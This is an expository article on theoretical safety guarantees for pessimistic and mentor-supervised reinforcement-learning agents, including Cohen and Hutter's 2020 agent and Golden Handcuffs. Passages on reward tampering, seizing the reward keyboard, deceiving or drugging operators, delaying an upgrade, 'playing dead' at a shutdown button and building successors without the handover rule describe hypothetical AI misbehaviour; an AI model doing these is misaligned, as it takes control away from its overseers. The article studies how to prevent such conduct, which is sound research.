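$$\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{\xi(h_{<t})}{w(\mu)\,\mu(h_{<t})}$$

When we average the updated inverse weight over the next observation and reward, using the true probabilities, those probabilities cancel against the denominator, leaving the old value. The inverse weight is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. By Doob's inequality, a non-negative martingale has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by treating the inverse weight as a share price.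 If the price had more than a $1/k$ chance of rising $k$-fold, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that level, which is impossible with a fair price.

So the truth's posterior has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever falling to $1/k$ of its prior. Bengio and colleagues also showed that this bound is tight, so it can't be improved in general. The copy is safe unless the truth's posterior falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, which is $1/k$ of the prior for $k=c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$. This gives the bound in the theorem.

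The agent does not cause $E$ as long as the copy is in the plausible set, because any plan whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers that plan. If no plan does, the zero condition applies and the agent must ask its mentor.

Doob's inequality covers all timesteps at once, so the bound is the same whether the agent runs for a thousand steps or a billion. The bound also holds however the actions are chosen, so an unlucky series of requests to the mentor can't weaken it.

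### How much pessimism is enough?

To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, the designers need

$$1-\beta\ \le\ 0.01\,c_E\,w(\mu)$$

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. Then $1-\beta$ can be at most 0.0000001, so the plausible set must cover at least 99.99999% of the posterior. A set that covers only 99% gives a bound of 1,000 on a probability, which is no guarantee.

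Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period, with the agent's posterior at the end of it serving as the new prior. If this raises the truth's weight to 0.5, the requirement relaxes to 0.000005. But the initial period doesn't help with $c_E$, because the mentor's data can't distinguish the copy from the truth either. Those data also can't rule out models that differ from the truth only after actions the mentor never takes, so the truth's weight may stay well below 1.

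These numbers are optimistic, because $c_E=0.001$ leaves only about ten bits to describe the event if the agent halves a model's prior weight for every extra bit in its description. An event that takes 100 bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Even if the true model had a weight of 0.5, $1-\beta$ could then be at most about $4\times10^{-33}$. The real world presumably takes much more than 100 bits to describe, so $w(\mu)$ would start out far below $8\times10^{-31}$. Ebtekar and Cohen point to this dependence on the environment's complexity as a weakness that their 2026 bound avoids.

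The agent may need less pessimism than the formula requires, because it adds models to its set in order of weight and reaches the copy once it has added every more probable model. If those models make up 90% of the posterior, a $\beta$ of 0.9 is enough to include a copy with a weight of only 0.0005. But this depends on how the remaining weight is spread out, which the designers would have trouble checking.

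Guarding against many events at once requires a $\beta$ closer to 1, though the chances of failure don't simply add up. The proof fails only through a fall in the truth's posterior, so a $\beta$ that works for the event with the smallest $c_E$ works for all the others. $\beta$ has to be closer to 1 because the copies share the prior. If a million events each need a different copy, at least one copy must have a weight of one in a million or less, and $1-\beta$ can be at most 0.00000001 for a 1% bound. With infinitely many such events, some copies have weights so small that the theorem gives no useful bound for them at any fixed $\beta$ below 1.

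In his thesis, Cohen summarises the theorem by saying that a "sufficiently pessimistic" agent would probably avoid any given novel event that its mentor would never cause. For each event and each acceptable chance of failure, some $\beta$ works, but no single $\beta$ works for all of them. The designers don't have to define the disaster they fear, but to choose $\beta$ they have to guess both how complicated it is and the truth's weight.

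### Events and their causes

The copy can protect against $E$ only if it is one of the agent's world-models, so those models must be able to detect $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by setting limits on computing time and memory and including every world-model within those limits. The copy must stay within them while simulating the true world and checking at every step whether $E$ has happened. If a world-model may use time proportional to $t^3$ for the first $t$ steps, the check at step $t$ may use time proportional to $t^2$. If world-models may use any amount of time polynomial in $t$, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

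Cohen's example in the announcement was the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The words "probably about to be" matter because the guarantee would be worthless if $E$ were the disaster itself, as it appears in the agent's observations. Suppose the agent took an action that made this disaster inevitable a day later. Once the disaster had arrived, any next action would complete $E$, so every plan would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would ask its mentor. The mentor would then count, under the theorem, as the one who caused $E$, and the guarantee would hold even though the agent's earlier action had made the disaster inevitable.

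To prevent this, the event has to be the earlier action that makes the disaster likely. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge in their announcement that such an action is also an event, but may not belong to the same complexity class. A program might easily recognise a flooded city from the agent's observations, but need an enormous amount of computation to work out which adjustment to a dam would flood it.

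Discounting gives a far-sighted agent some protection beyond what the theorem guarantees. If a plan is certain to cause $E$ in $k$ steps, the agent collects reward in the copy only until then, so the plan's worst-case value is at most $1-\gamma^k$. For $\gamma=0.999$ and a disaster ten steps away, this is about 0.01, and almost any safe plan would be better. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a disaster fifty steps away, it is 0.995, so the agent might well start the plan and refuse only at the end.

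Harms that build up from familiar steps are a harder case for the theorem. Suppose an agent runs a factory and releases a little waste into a river every day, as its mentor used to do. No single release is new, but an event can depend on the whole history, so "the total has passed 1,000 tonnes" is an unprecedented event. It is also easy to compute if the history records the amounts. The copy for this event stops the agent from making the release that would take the total past 1,000 tonnes. The agent may then ask its mentor, and a mentor who isn't keeping count will make that release as usual.

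In Cohen and Hutter's coin-toss example, the agent comes to choose heads more often than its mentor's fair coin does. Let $E$ be the event that an observer of the actions becomes 99% certain that they come from a slightly biased coin rather than a fair one. If the mentor chose every action, $E$ would have only a small probability, but with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1 for every $\beta$. The safety theorem still applies, so a very pessimistic agent will almost never be the one to trigger $E$. Together, the two results imply that the mentor almost always triggers $E$ unknowingly with its own toss, after the agent's ordinary choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty.

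### What the theorem assumes about the mentor and the world

The theorem assumes nothing about how safe the mentor is. It guarantees that $E$ will probably never happen only if the mentor never causes $E$ from any position the agent might hand over. As the coin example shows, a mentor that would rarely cause $E$ when working alone isn't enough. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent, whose mentors inherit the results of others' actions.

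One corollary of the theorem satisfies this condition by definition. Let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives a probability of exactly zero in that situation. The mentor can never cause $E$, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, so $E$ will probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter call this "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". The corollary applies if a program within the chosen limits can decide whether the mentor's probability is zero. It is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't cover actions with any probability above zero, such as one that a tired mentor might take once in a billion tries.

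Once the mentor has caused $E$, the next reward refutes the copy, because the copy predicts a reward of 0 and the designers keep all real rewards above 0. The theorem then gives no further protection against $E$. The second occurrence of $E$ is a different event with its own copy, which predicts rewards of 0 only after that occurrence. This copy has a somewhat lower prior weight if it takes longer to describe. A very pessimistic agent might therefore have to watch its mentor press the red button several times before it presses the button too.

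The theorem also requires *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. If it isn't, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound is meaningless. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption harmless when the models include every world that a computer program could simulate, but no computer could run an agent that uses all of them. A practical agent would have a much smaller set of models, which would almost certainly not include the real world.

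The theorem assumes that the true world-model is among the agent's models, but its mechanism can work without that assumption. Any world-model $\nu$ can have a copy that matches it until $E$ and gives no reward afterwards, and this copy keeps a fixed share of $\nu$'s weight until $E$ happens. Any false model with enough weight can therefore stop the agent from causing $E$. The proof uses the true model to guarantee that at least one model always has enough weight. Without it, the posterior might keep shifting among many poor models, none of which keeps enough weight for its copy to stay in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues also need the truth to have some prior weight for their bounds on the probability of harm. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for one model that describes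 everything correctly.

### Does it stop reward tampering?

Let $E$ be the agent's first attempt to interfere with its reward channel. Real rewards arrive through this channel, so the true environment may well be a proximal model, in which tampering increases reward. The theorem still applies, because the copy matches the true environment on everything the agent has seen but predicts a reward of 0 forever after the first attempt, which gives tampering a worst-case value of 0. The agent doesn't need to know what its designers intended. But tampering must be recognisable from the history within the computing limits, and $\beta$ must be extremely close to 1. Holding a piece of paper in front of a camera is probably easy enough to describe, but describing tampering in general, including methods that nobody has thought of, might take far more bits.

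Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that needs much less pessimism. They imagine an agent whose operators in Oxford type its rewards on a keyboard. In the proximal model, reward depends on which keys are pressed, and in the distal model, it depends on how satisfied the operators are. Suppose honest work is worth 0.6 in both models, and seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the proximal model and 0.05 in the distal model. If the proximal model has a weight of 80% and the distal model 20%, an ordinary Bayesian agent values the seizure at 0.81 and seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with a $\beta$ of 0.8 or more has to keep both models, so it values the seizure at 0.05 and continues to work.

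The margin here is much wider than in the experiment with the piece of paper, where the pessimist compared 0.6 with 0.5994. A brief test loses little even if the distal model is right, but a takeover permanently angers the operators. So the argument is strongest against the plans that would do the most harm.

The argument depends on what the distal model contains. Cohen and Hutter write only that the value of tampering in the benign model "would presumably be small". But if reward tracks the operators' satisfaction, an agent that deceives or drugs them may score well in that model too. A single successful act of tampering, even an accidental one by the mentor, would also rule out the distal model. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the question. They regard both the case for worrying about tampering and their reassurance as informal, and they argue that reassurance should have to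 meet a higher standard than the worry.

A later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, restates the argument for an agent trained against the kind of adversary Cohen had suggested. The adversary's world-model must fit the training data almost as well as the best model. If tampering was always punished in the data, the adversary can choose a model that predicts punishment for all tampering, even if the most likely model predicts it only for failed attempts. The essay's argument therefore relies on examples of punished tampering, whereas the 2020 theorem requires none because the copy is among the agent's models from the start.

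Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that learns to predict harm from records of past harm. Its data may fit both the theory that a record means harm occurred and the theory that it means only that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish these theories, and a large enough plausible set will very probably contain both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could try to avoid the first instance of tampering. If it failed, the data would start to favour the second theory.

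Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if some plan could cause it, now or later, and still have a positive value from then on. They also proved, as a corollary of the safety theorem, that with at least the same probability, no unprecedented event within the computing limits is useful in this sense to the pessimistic agent. If the agent has never controlled a power grid, taking control of one can't improve the worst case of any plan, because the copy cancels all reward from that point on.

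However, the copy cancels the reward no matter who causes the event, so the agent may have a reason to prevent new events. Suppose its operators want to install an unprecedented upgrade. In one plausible world-model, all reward stops once they install it, so the agent may prefer plans that delay the upgrade. The theorem would rule out unprecedented methods that are simple enough to describe, but the agent might still use familiar ones, such as asking for more time.

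## Can the same caution come from the scale of rewards?

The 2020 agent gets its caution from a minimum over plausible world-models. Golden Handcuffs, the agent that Ebtekar and Cohen presented in April 2026, instead maximises average value over all its world-models. An ordinary Bayesian agent does the same, but some of Golden Handcuffs' models predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never receives such a loss, but it never completely rules one out.

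Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step from familiar work and discovers a new scheme that would probably earn 1 per step. It assigns a probability of 0.1% to models in which the scheme leads to the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the scheme's expected reward is 0.999 per step, and the agent adopts it. If the lowest possible reward is $-999$, the expected reward is $0.999-0.001\times 999=0$, and the agent stays with the familiar work. It would then switch only if the probability of disaster were below 0.04%. The name "golden handcuffs" comes from pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave.

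### When scale matters

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, normally doesn't change how an agent ranks its plans. The scale matters only when something else stays fixed while the rewards change.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a case of this in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that averages over every environment a program could simulate. Some of those programs stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and showed that AIXI in effect assigns death a reward of 0. They proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are non-negative, but seeks it if all rewards are negative.

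*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which shifting the rewards reverses the agent's preference. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. With heavy discounting, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to $-2$ and $-1/3$, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action. This happens because the reward after the interaction ends is still 0, which is now higher than the reward for either action.

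Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability represents a probability of death. They think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. An agent that treated it this way and assumed the worst would assign a stuck program the lowest value in its reward range. For Golden Handcuffs, that value would be $-L$, which would make the agent even more cautious.

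Neural networks show a similar effect. The fixed point is the network's initial estimate of an action's value, which is usually close to 0. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that adding 1 to every reward raises the true discounted total by 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. The estimates for untried actions then start about 100 too low, so the agent sticks to actions it has data on. Subtracting a constant makes untried actions look too good, which encourages exploration.

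Golden Handcuffs deliberately breaks the symmetry by extending the range of rewards that the agent considers possible, while real rewards stay between 0 and 1.

### The handover rule

At each step the agent calculates $V_\xi^*(h_{<t})$, the value of its best plan when it averages over all its world-models ($\xi$ stands for this average). If this value is above $-1$, the agent takes the plan's next action. Otherwise, it hands over to a mentor.

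No plan can really be worth less than 0, so a predicted value of $-1$ always comes from losses that the agent considers possible but has never seen. If the probability of a permanent loss is $p$ whatever the agent does, then

$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\ \le\ (1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)\ =\ 1-(L+1)\,p$$

The right-hand side is $-1$ or less as soon as $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. For $L=999$ this is 0.2%.

The agent can usually avoid unfamiliar risks by keeping to a familiar plan, as in the example of the new scheme. It hands over control only when even its best plan looks bad, for instance because something unfamiliar has just happened and every response might be disastrous.

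The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, because it would otherwise never learn what its mentors can do. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the chance of a handover at the millionth step is 1%. Each turn then lasts about 230 steps, long enough to cover 90% of the discounted future. An average of 100 steps pass between turns, so the mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time. By step $10^{12}$, this would fall to about 4%.

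### Measuring novelty with a stopping program

To prove anything about novel events, Ebtekar and Cohen need a definition of novelty that doesn't depend on a list of things to watch for. They use *stopping complexity*, an idea from Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without looking any further ahead.

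Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain stopping complexity with directions for a driver. "Take the 7,341st exit" gets longer as the number grows, while "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. A moment therefore has low stopping complexity if something easy to describe has just happened for the first time, such as a flood or the press of a red button. An ordinary working day in the agent's tenth year has high stopping complexity, because little except its date distinguishes it from the days around it.

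Few moments in a history can have low stopping complexity, because a program halts at most once in any one history and there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. Fewer than 1,024 moments in an infinite history can therefore have a stopping complexity below ten bits, as Andreev and colleagues show for a closely related version of the measure.

The measure also picks out some uninteresting moments. Early steps have low complexity because their numbers are short, and so do later steps with simple numbers, such as $2^{40}$. An agent with a large $L$ might hand over at such a step only because its number is simple.

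Andreev and colleagues do not allow directions such as "the last exit before the bridge", because the driver can't yet see the bridge. The same restriction applies to disasters. In the 2020 theorem's dam example, a program can't halt at "the last adjustment before the flood". It can halt at "the first adjustment that will cause a flood", but only if it includes enough of a model of the river to identify that adjustment, and those bits count towards its length. Ebtekar and Cohen at least set no limit on how long the program may run.

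### The safety proof

For every possible world, the proof constructs a version in which rewards can fall permanently to $-L$. AIXI's prior, which Golden Handcuffs also uses, amounts to running a universal computer on a program of random bits. Some of those programs begin with a fixed instruction, $i$, that makes the computer run two other programs side by side. The first generates a world in the usual way. The second reads the history as it unfolds, and if it halts, every reward from then on is $-L$.

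The chance that random bits begin with this instruction is $2^{-|i|}$, where $|i|$ is its length in bits. The first program is itself random, so it accounts for the agent's history exactly as well as the whole prior does. The second halts at exactly this moment with a probability that Ebtekar and Cohen call the *stopping probability*, $M_{\text{stop}}$. A halting program of $n$ bits contributes $2^{-n}$ to it, so low stopping complexity means a high stopping probability. Together these give

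$$P(\text{permanent loss from now on}\mid h_{<t})\ \ge\ 2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$$

The agent hands over when the left-hand side reaches $2/(L+1)$, so it must hand over whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$ is at least $2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$. The same calculation applies to the history plus a proposed action, so the optimiser never takes an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

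Now let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. "Halt the first time $E$ happens" takes only slightly more than $K(E)$ bits. It follows that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimiser never triggers $E$ until a mentor has done so. The constant $C$ depends on the choice of universal computer, not on the event or the history.

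This argument doesn't refer to the true environment. The doomed versions together form a copy of the whole prior, so the guarantee holds with certainty, even if the true environment is not among the agent's models. The 2020 proof, by contrast, fails if bad luck lowers the true environment's weight too far.

A larger $L$ also extends the protection beyond the first occurrence. "Halt the $n$th time $E$ happens" needs extra bits to state $n$, and Ebtekar and Cohen show that the optimiser can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

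$$n\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum (ten spare bits), the optimiser cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences. The same formula applies if $E$ is an unfamiliar event that the agent only observes, such as a flood, and we count the steps since it began. With the minimum $L$, the optimiser might regain control one step after the flood appears, but with 1,024 times that, the mentors keep control for roughly 37 steps, which they could use to repair the damage or shut the agent down.

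A larger $L$ also helps with delayed disasters. Discounting made the 2020 agent less likely to reject a plan that would not cause $E$ until fifty steps later. In Golden Handcuffs, a plan that is certain to cause $E$ in $k$ steps, with a probability $p$ of permanent loss afterwards, is worth at most $1-(L+1)\,p\,\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=50$, making $L$ about 200 times larger offsets the delay.

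### What a larger $L$ costs

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires. The 0.2% example is therefore misleading about what protection requires. Since 999 is less than $2^{10}$, the theorem gives that agent a guarantee only for events where $K(E)+C$ is below ten bits, and the instruction for running two programs side by side would probably take more than ten bits on its own. For an event of 100 bits, $L$ has to be at least $10^{30}$ even if we ignore $C$.

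A larger $L$ makes the agent ask for help more often. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of steps on which the predicted value is $-1$ or less, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is again the prior weight of the true environment. The reason is that false alarms count as evidence. When the agent gives some probability to a negative reward and a normal reward arrives instead, the models that predicted the loss lose weight to the truth. The truth can gain only a limited amount in this way, which is where $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ comes from. A predicted value of $-1$ requires an average probability of at least $1/L$ for losses over the discounted future, so each alarm uses up some of that amount.

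With $L=999$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$, the bound is about 6.9 million steps, or 80 days at one step per second. Raising $L$ to $2^{20}$ would increase it to about 230 years.

This is only an upper bound, but the safety theorem implies that the amount of help the agent needs does grow almost in proportion to $L$. Let $E$ be the event that the agent takes any action at all, and suppose it is a ten-bit event. This event happens at every step, so its $n$th occurrence is the $n$th step. If $L$ is large enough to protect against a 40-bit event, the formula for repeated events implies that the optimiser cannot act for the first 2.4 million steps. If $L$ protects against a 100-bit event, mentors have to choose every action for the first $2\times 10^{23}$ steps. Cohen and Hutter suggested an initial period of mentor control as an option, but in Golden Handcuffs a large $L$ makes it compulsory.

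The capability result compares the agent with whichever mentor would do best from the agent's current position, which can be a different mentor in each situation. For any fixed margin, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than that margin grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far, so the average shortfall shrinks to zero. The exponent comes from balancing the steps handed to a mentor against the errors that remain because the agent doesn't explore more often. Handing over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ takes about $T^{2/3}$ steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the remaining errors also add up to about $T^{2/3}$.

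Ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion, but the constants are enormous. Ebtekar and Cohen give an explicit bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls. That sum can never exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only once it falls below $T$. With one mentor and the numbers used above for $L=999$, this happens only after about $2\times 10^{25}$ steps. The agent may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that within any realistic lifetime.

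### Compared with the 2020 agent

Golden Handcuffs is simpler to describe because it does not rank world-models, use hypotheses about how the mentor behaves, or compare three numbers to decide whether to ask the mentor. It also gives rates, which Cohen and Hutter wanted but could not provide.

| | 2020 agent | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case over a plausible set | Average that includes rewards of $-L$ |
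| Setting that controls it | $\beta$, close to 1 | $L$, very large |
| Chance of being first to cause $E$ | At most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ | Zero if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |
| Events covered | Recognisable within set limits on time and memory | Recognisable by a short enough program |
| Performance against the mentor | Matches it eventually, with no rate | Falls short on about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps |
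| Requests for help | Probability goes to 0; the total may be infinite | About $T^{2/3}\log T$ to explore, plus a finite expected number for safety |

The biggest improvement is in how the bounds depend on the complexity of the true environment. If that environment takes a million bits to describe, its prior weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the 2020 bound requires $1-\beta$ to be smaller than that. In Golden Handcuffs, this weight doesn't affect safety, and it affects the number of safety handovers only through its logarithm, which has a magnitude of about 693,000. Both bounds still worsen exponentially with the complexity of the event, so neither result makes it easy to guard against disasters that take long descriptions.

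The 2020 theorem has one practical advantage, since it allows a set of world-models with limits on computing time. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that their agent could use a similar restriction, though it would then cover only events that a program can recognise quickly. They expect the restricted agent to be very slow as well.

### Can anyone build it?

Golden Handcuffs is not computable, because no program can decide in general whether the predicted value is $-1$ or less. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even a program that keeps revising its answer forever is not guaranteed to eventually settle on AIXI's actions. They also showed that such a program can settle on actions within any chosen margin of optimal. But the program can't detect when it has settled, so the result is little help to an agent that has to act now.

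The constant $C$ is another obstacle. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Golden Handcuffs keeps its safety guarantee whichever computer is chosen, but a bad choice could make $C$, and therefore the required $L$, arbitrarily large.

Ebtekar and Cohen point to recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate the kind of universal prediction that AIXI uses. If so, engineers might be able to train an approximate version of the proposed agent. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they say only experiments can show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

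*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, published in October 2026, analyzes approximation for agents that plan over a limited number of steps. If the learned predictor's probabilities for future events can be wrong by up to $b$, the predicted value can be wrong by up to $(L+1)\,b$. To never miss a handover, the agent must raise its threshold by the same amount. With $L=999$ and an error of 0.2%, the threshold rises from $-1$ to 1, the highest value possible, so the agent always hands over. This error is as large as the 0.2% probability that should trigger a handover, so the predictor can't detect that probability reliably. For $L=2^{100}$, the errors would have to be smaller than about $10^{-30}$.

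A low average error in training is not enough either. The error after a particular history can be as large as the average error divided by the probability of that history in training. Suppose a predictor is perfect except after one observation that occurs in one episode in a million. Its average error can be a millionth of a bit even though its value estimate after that observation is off by half of the ordinary 0-to-1 reward range. Training rarely contains novel situations, so the approximation may fail where the handover rule matters most.

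### Successors without the restraint

The last limitation that Ebtekar and Cohen discuss would remain even with unlimited computing power. The agent might build a successor that has no handover rule. If a mentor then took over the original agent, the mentor might have no way to stop the successor.

The agent plans as if it would always stay in control, so it has no reason to fight a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older idea for a shutdown button, in which the agent plans as if nobody will press it. Such an agent wouldn't spend resources protecting the button. But it might learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that ignored it, and so "play dead" whenever they press it. This would leave it open to losing reward, and it might seek power to avoid that. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own predictions trigger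 the handover. But this gives the agent no reason to pass the handover rule on to anything it builds.

The safety theorem gives some protection here, because building a first successor is an unprecedented event. If $L$ is large enough, the optimiser won't be the first to build one. But this requires a short program that can recognise a successor in any form, from a copy on another server to a set of instructions for a contractor. The protection also ends once mentors have built such systems often enough, and human mentors who work in software might do so every week.

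## How much help is needed, and from what kind of mentor?

The 2020 agent and Golden Handcuffs are only as safe as the mentors who take over from them, and both may need those mentors for an impractically long time. Other researchers have studied how little help an agent needs. Their designs need less help but rely on stronger assumptions, either about the helper or about how well lessons from one situation carry over to another.

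### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues designed as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, leaves all exploration to its mentor. It usually acts as an ordinary Bayesian agent would, but at random moments it lets the mentor act, more often when it expects to learn more.

It measures learning by how far its posterior moves. If $h$ is the history now and $h'$ is the history after the mentor has acted for a few steps, the *information gain* is

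$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi\mid h')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid h')}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h)}$$

where $\nu$ runs over world-models and $\pi$ over hypotheses about the mentor's policy. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the first toss brings an average of 0.28 bits. After fifty heads and fifty tails, another toss brings about 0.007. Mentee works out the gain it expects from mentor turns of every length and combines the results into one probability of asking.

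Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so Mentee can expect to learn only a finite amount. If the probability of asking the mentor for help kept returning to some fixed positive level, that expected amount would be infinite, so the probability must go to 0. By then Mentee can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over, and it would switch plans if its own plan earned less reward. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, though the proof doesn't show how quickly.

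Mentee seeks information about the mentor even when that information is useless. If the mentor chooses between two identical doors by a complicated private rule, Mentee will ask for demonstrations to learn the rule. The 2020 agent asks only when the mentor might earn more reward than it would.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which some cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. So a mentor whose only skill was avoiding traps was enough, at least in a world this small.

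Mentee has no special protection between requests to its mentor. It maximises an average, so if it generalises badly, it can enter a trap without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe.

### A short list of possible worlds

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* does give rates. The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each pairing a finite MDP with a policy for the helper, called the advisor. The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the advisor may take suboptimal actions almost 99% of the time, as long as none of them lowers that value.

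The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed period. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still holds implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent lets the advisor decide. Seeing the advisor take the action once in that state rules out every such hypothesis, so the agent can then take it there without delegating.

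The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, since a far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise delay it forever. It may discard the true hypothesis by accident, but the martingale argument from the 2020 safety theorem shows that the probability of this is at most $\eta N$. A term of this size appears in Kosoy's regret bound.

For an agent that plans about $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, the bound on total regret grows like $H^{3/4}$ and the bound on the number of delegations like $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring how both bounds depend on the number of hypotheses $N$, a horizon of a million steps would give a regret of about 32,000 and 32 delegations. Even without the other factors, the regret bound is informative only once $H$ exceeds $N^6$, which is $10^{18}$ steps for a thousand hypotheses.

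The regret here is relative to the best policy, whereas Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor. The delegative agent can become far better than its advisor because the advisor only needs to take the best action occasionally. But the agent must be able to list every possible world in advance, and its advisor must never risk entering a trap. An advisor with even a one-in-a-million chance of entering one isn't $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$.

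### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without hypotheses about the world. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a disaster for a whole society. In each round $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds, so the regret is

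$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The total regret has to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. Learning theory usually asks only that the average regret per round shrink to zero, but a risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. The agent learns only by asking the mentor. It never sees the payoffs, since in real life people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

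What the mentor teaches about one input carries over to others through an assumption called *local generalization*. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The assumption is that borrowing the mentor's answer from a similar case is almost as safe as asking again. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when inputs are described by size alone, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the description, but it needs to measure how far an input is from those it has asked about.

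Plaut and colleagues proved that even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would. For example, a million rounds might have inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000 (with $L=1$). Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Although each mistake carries little risk, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

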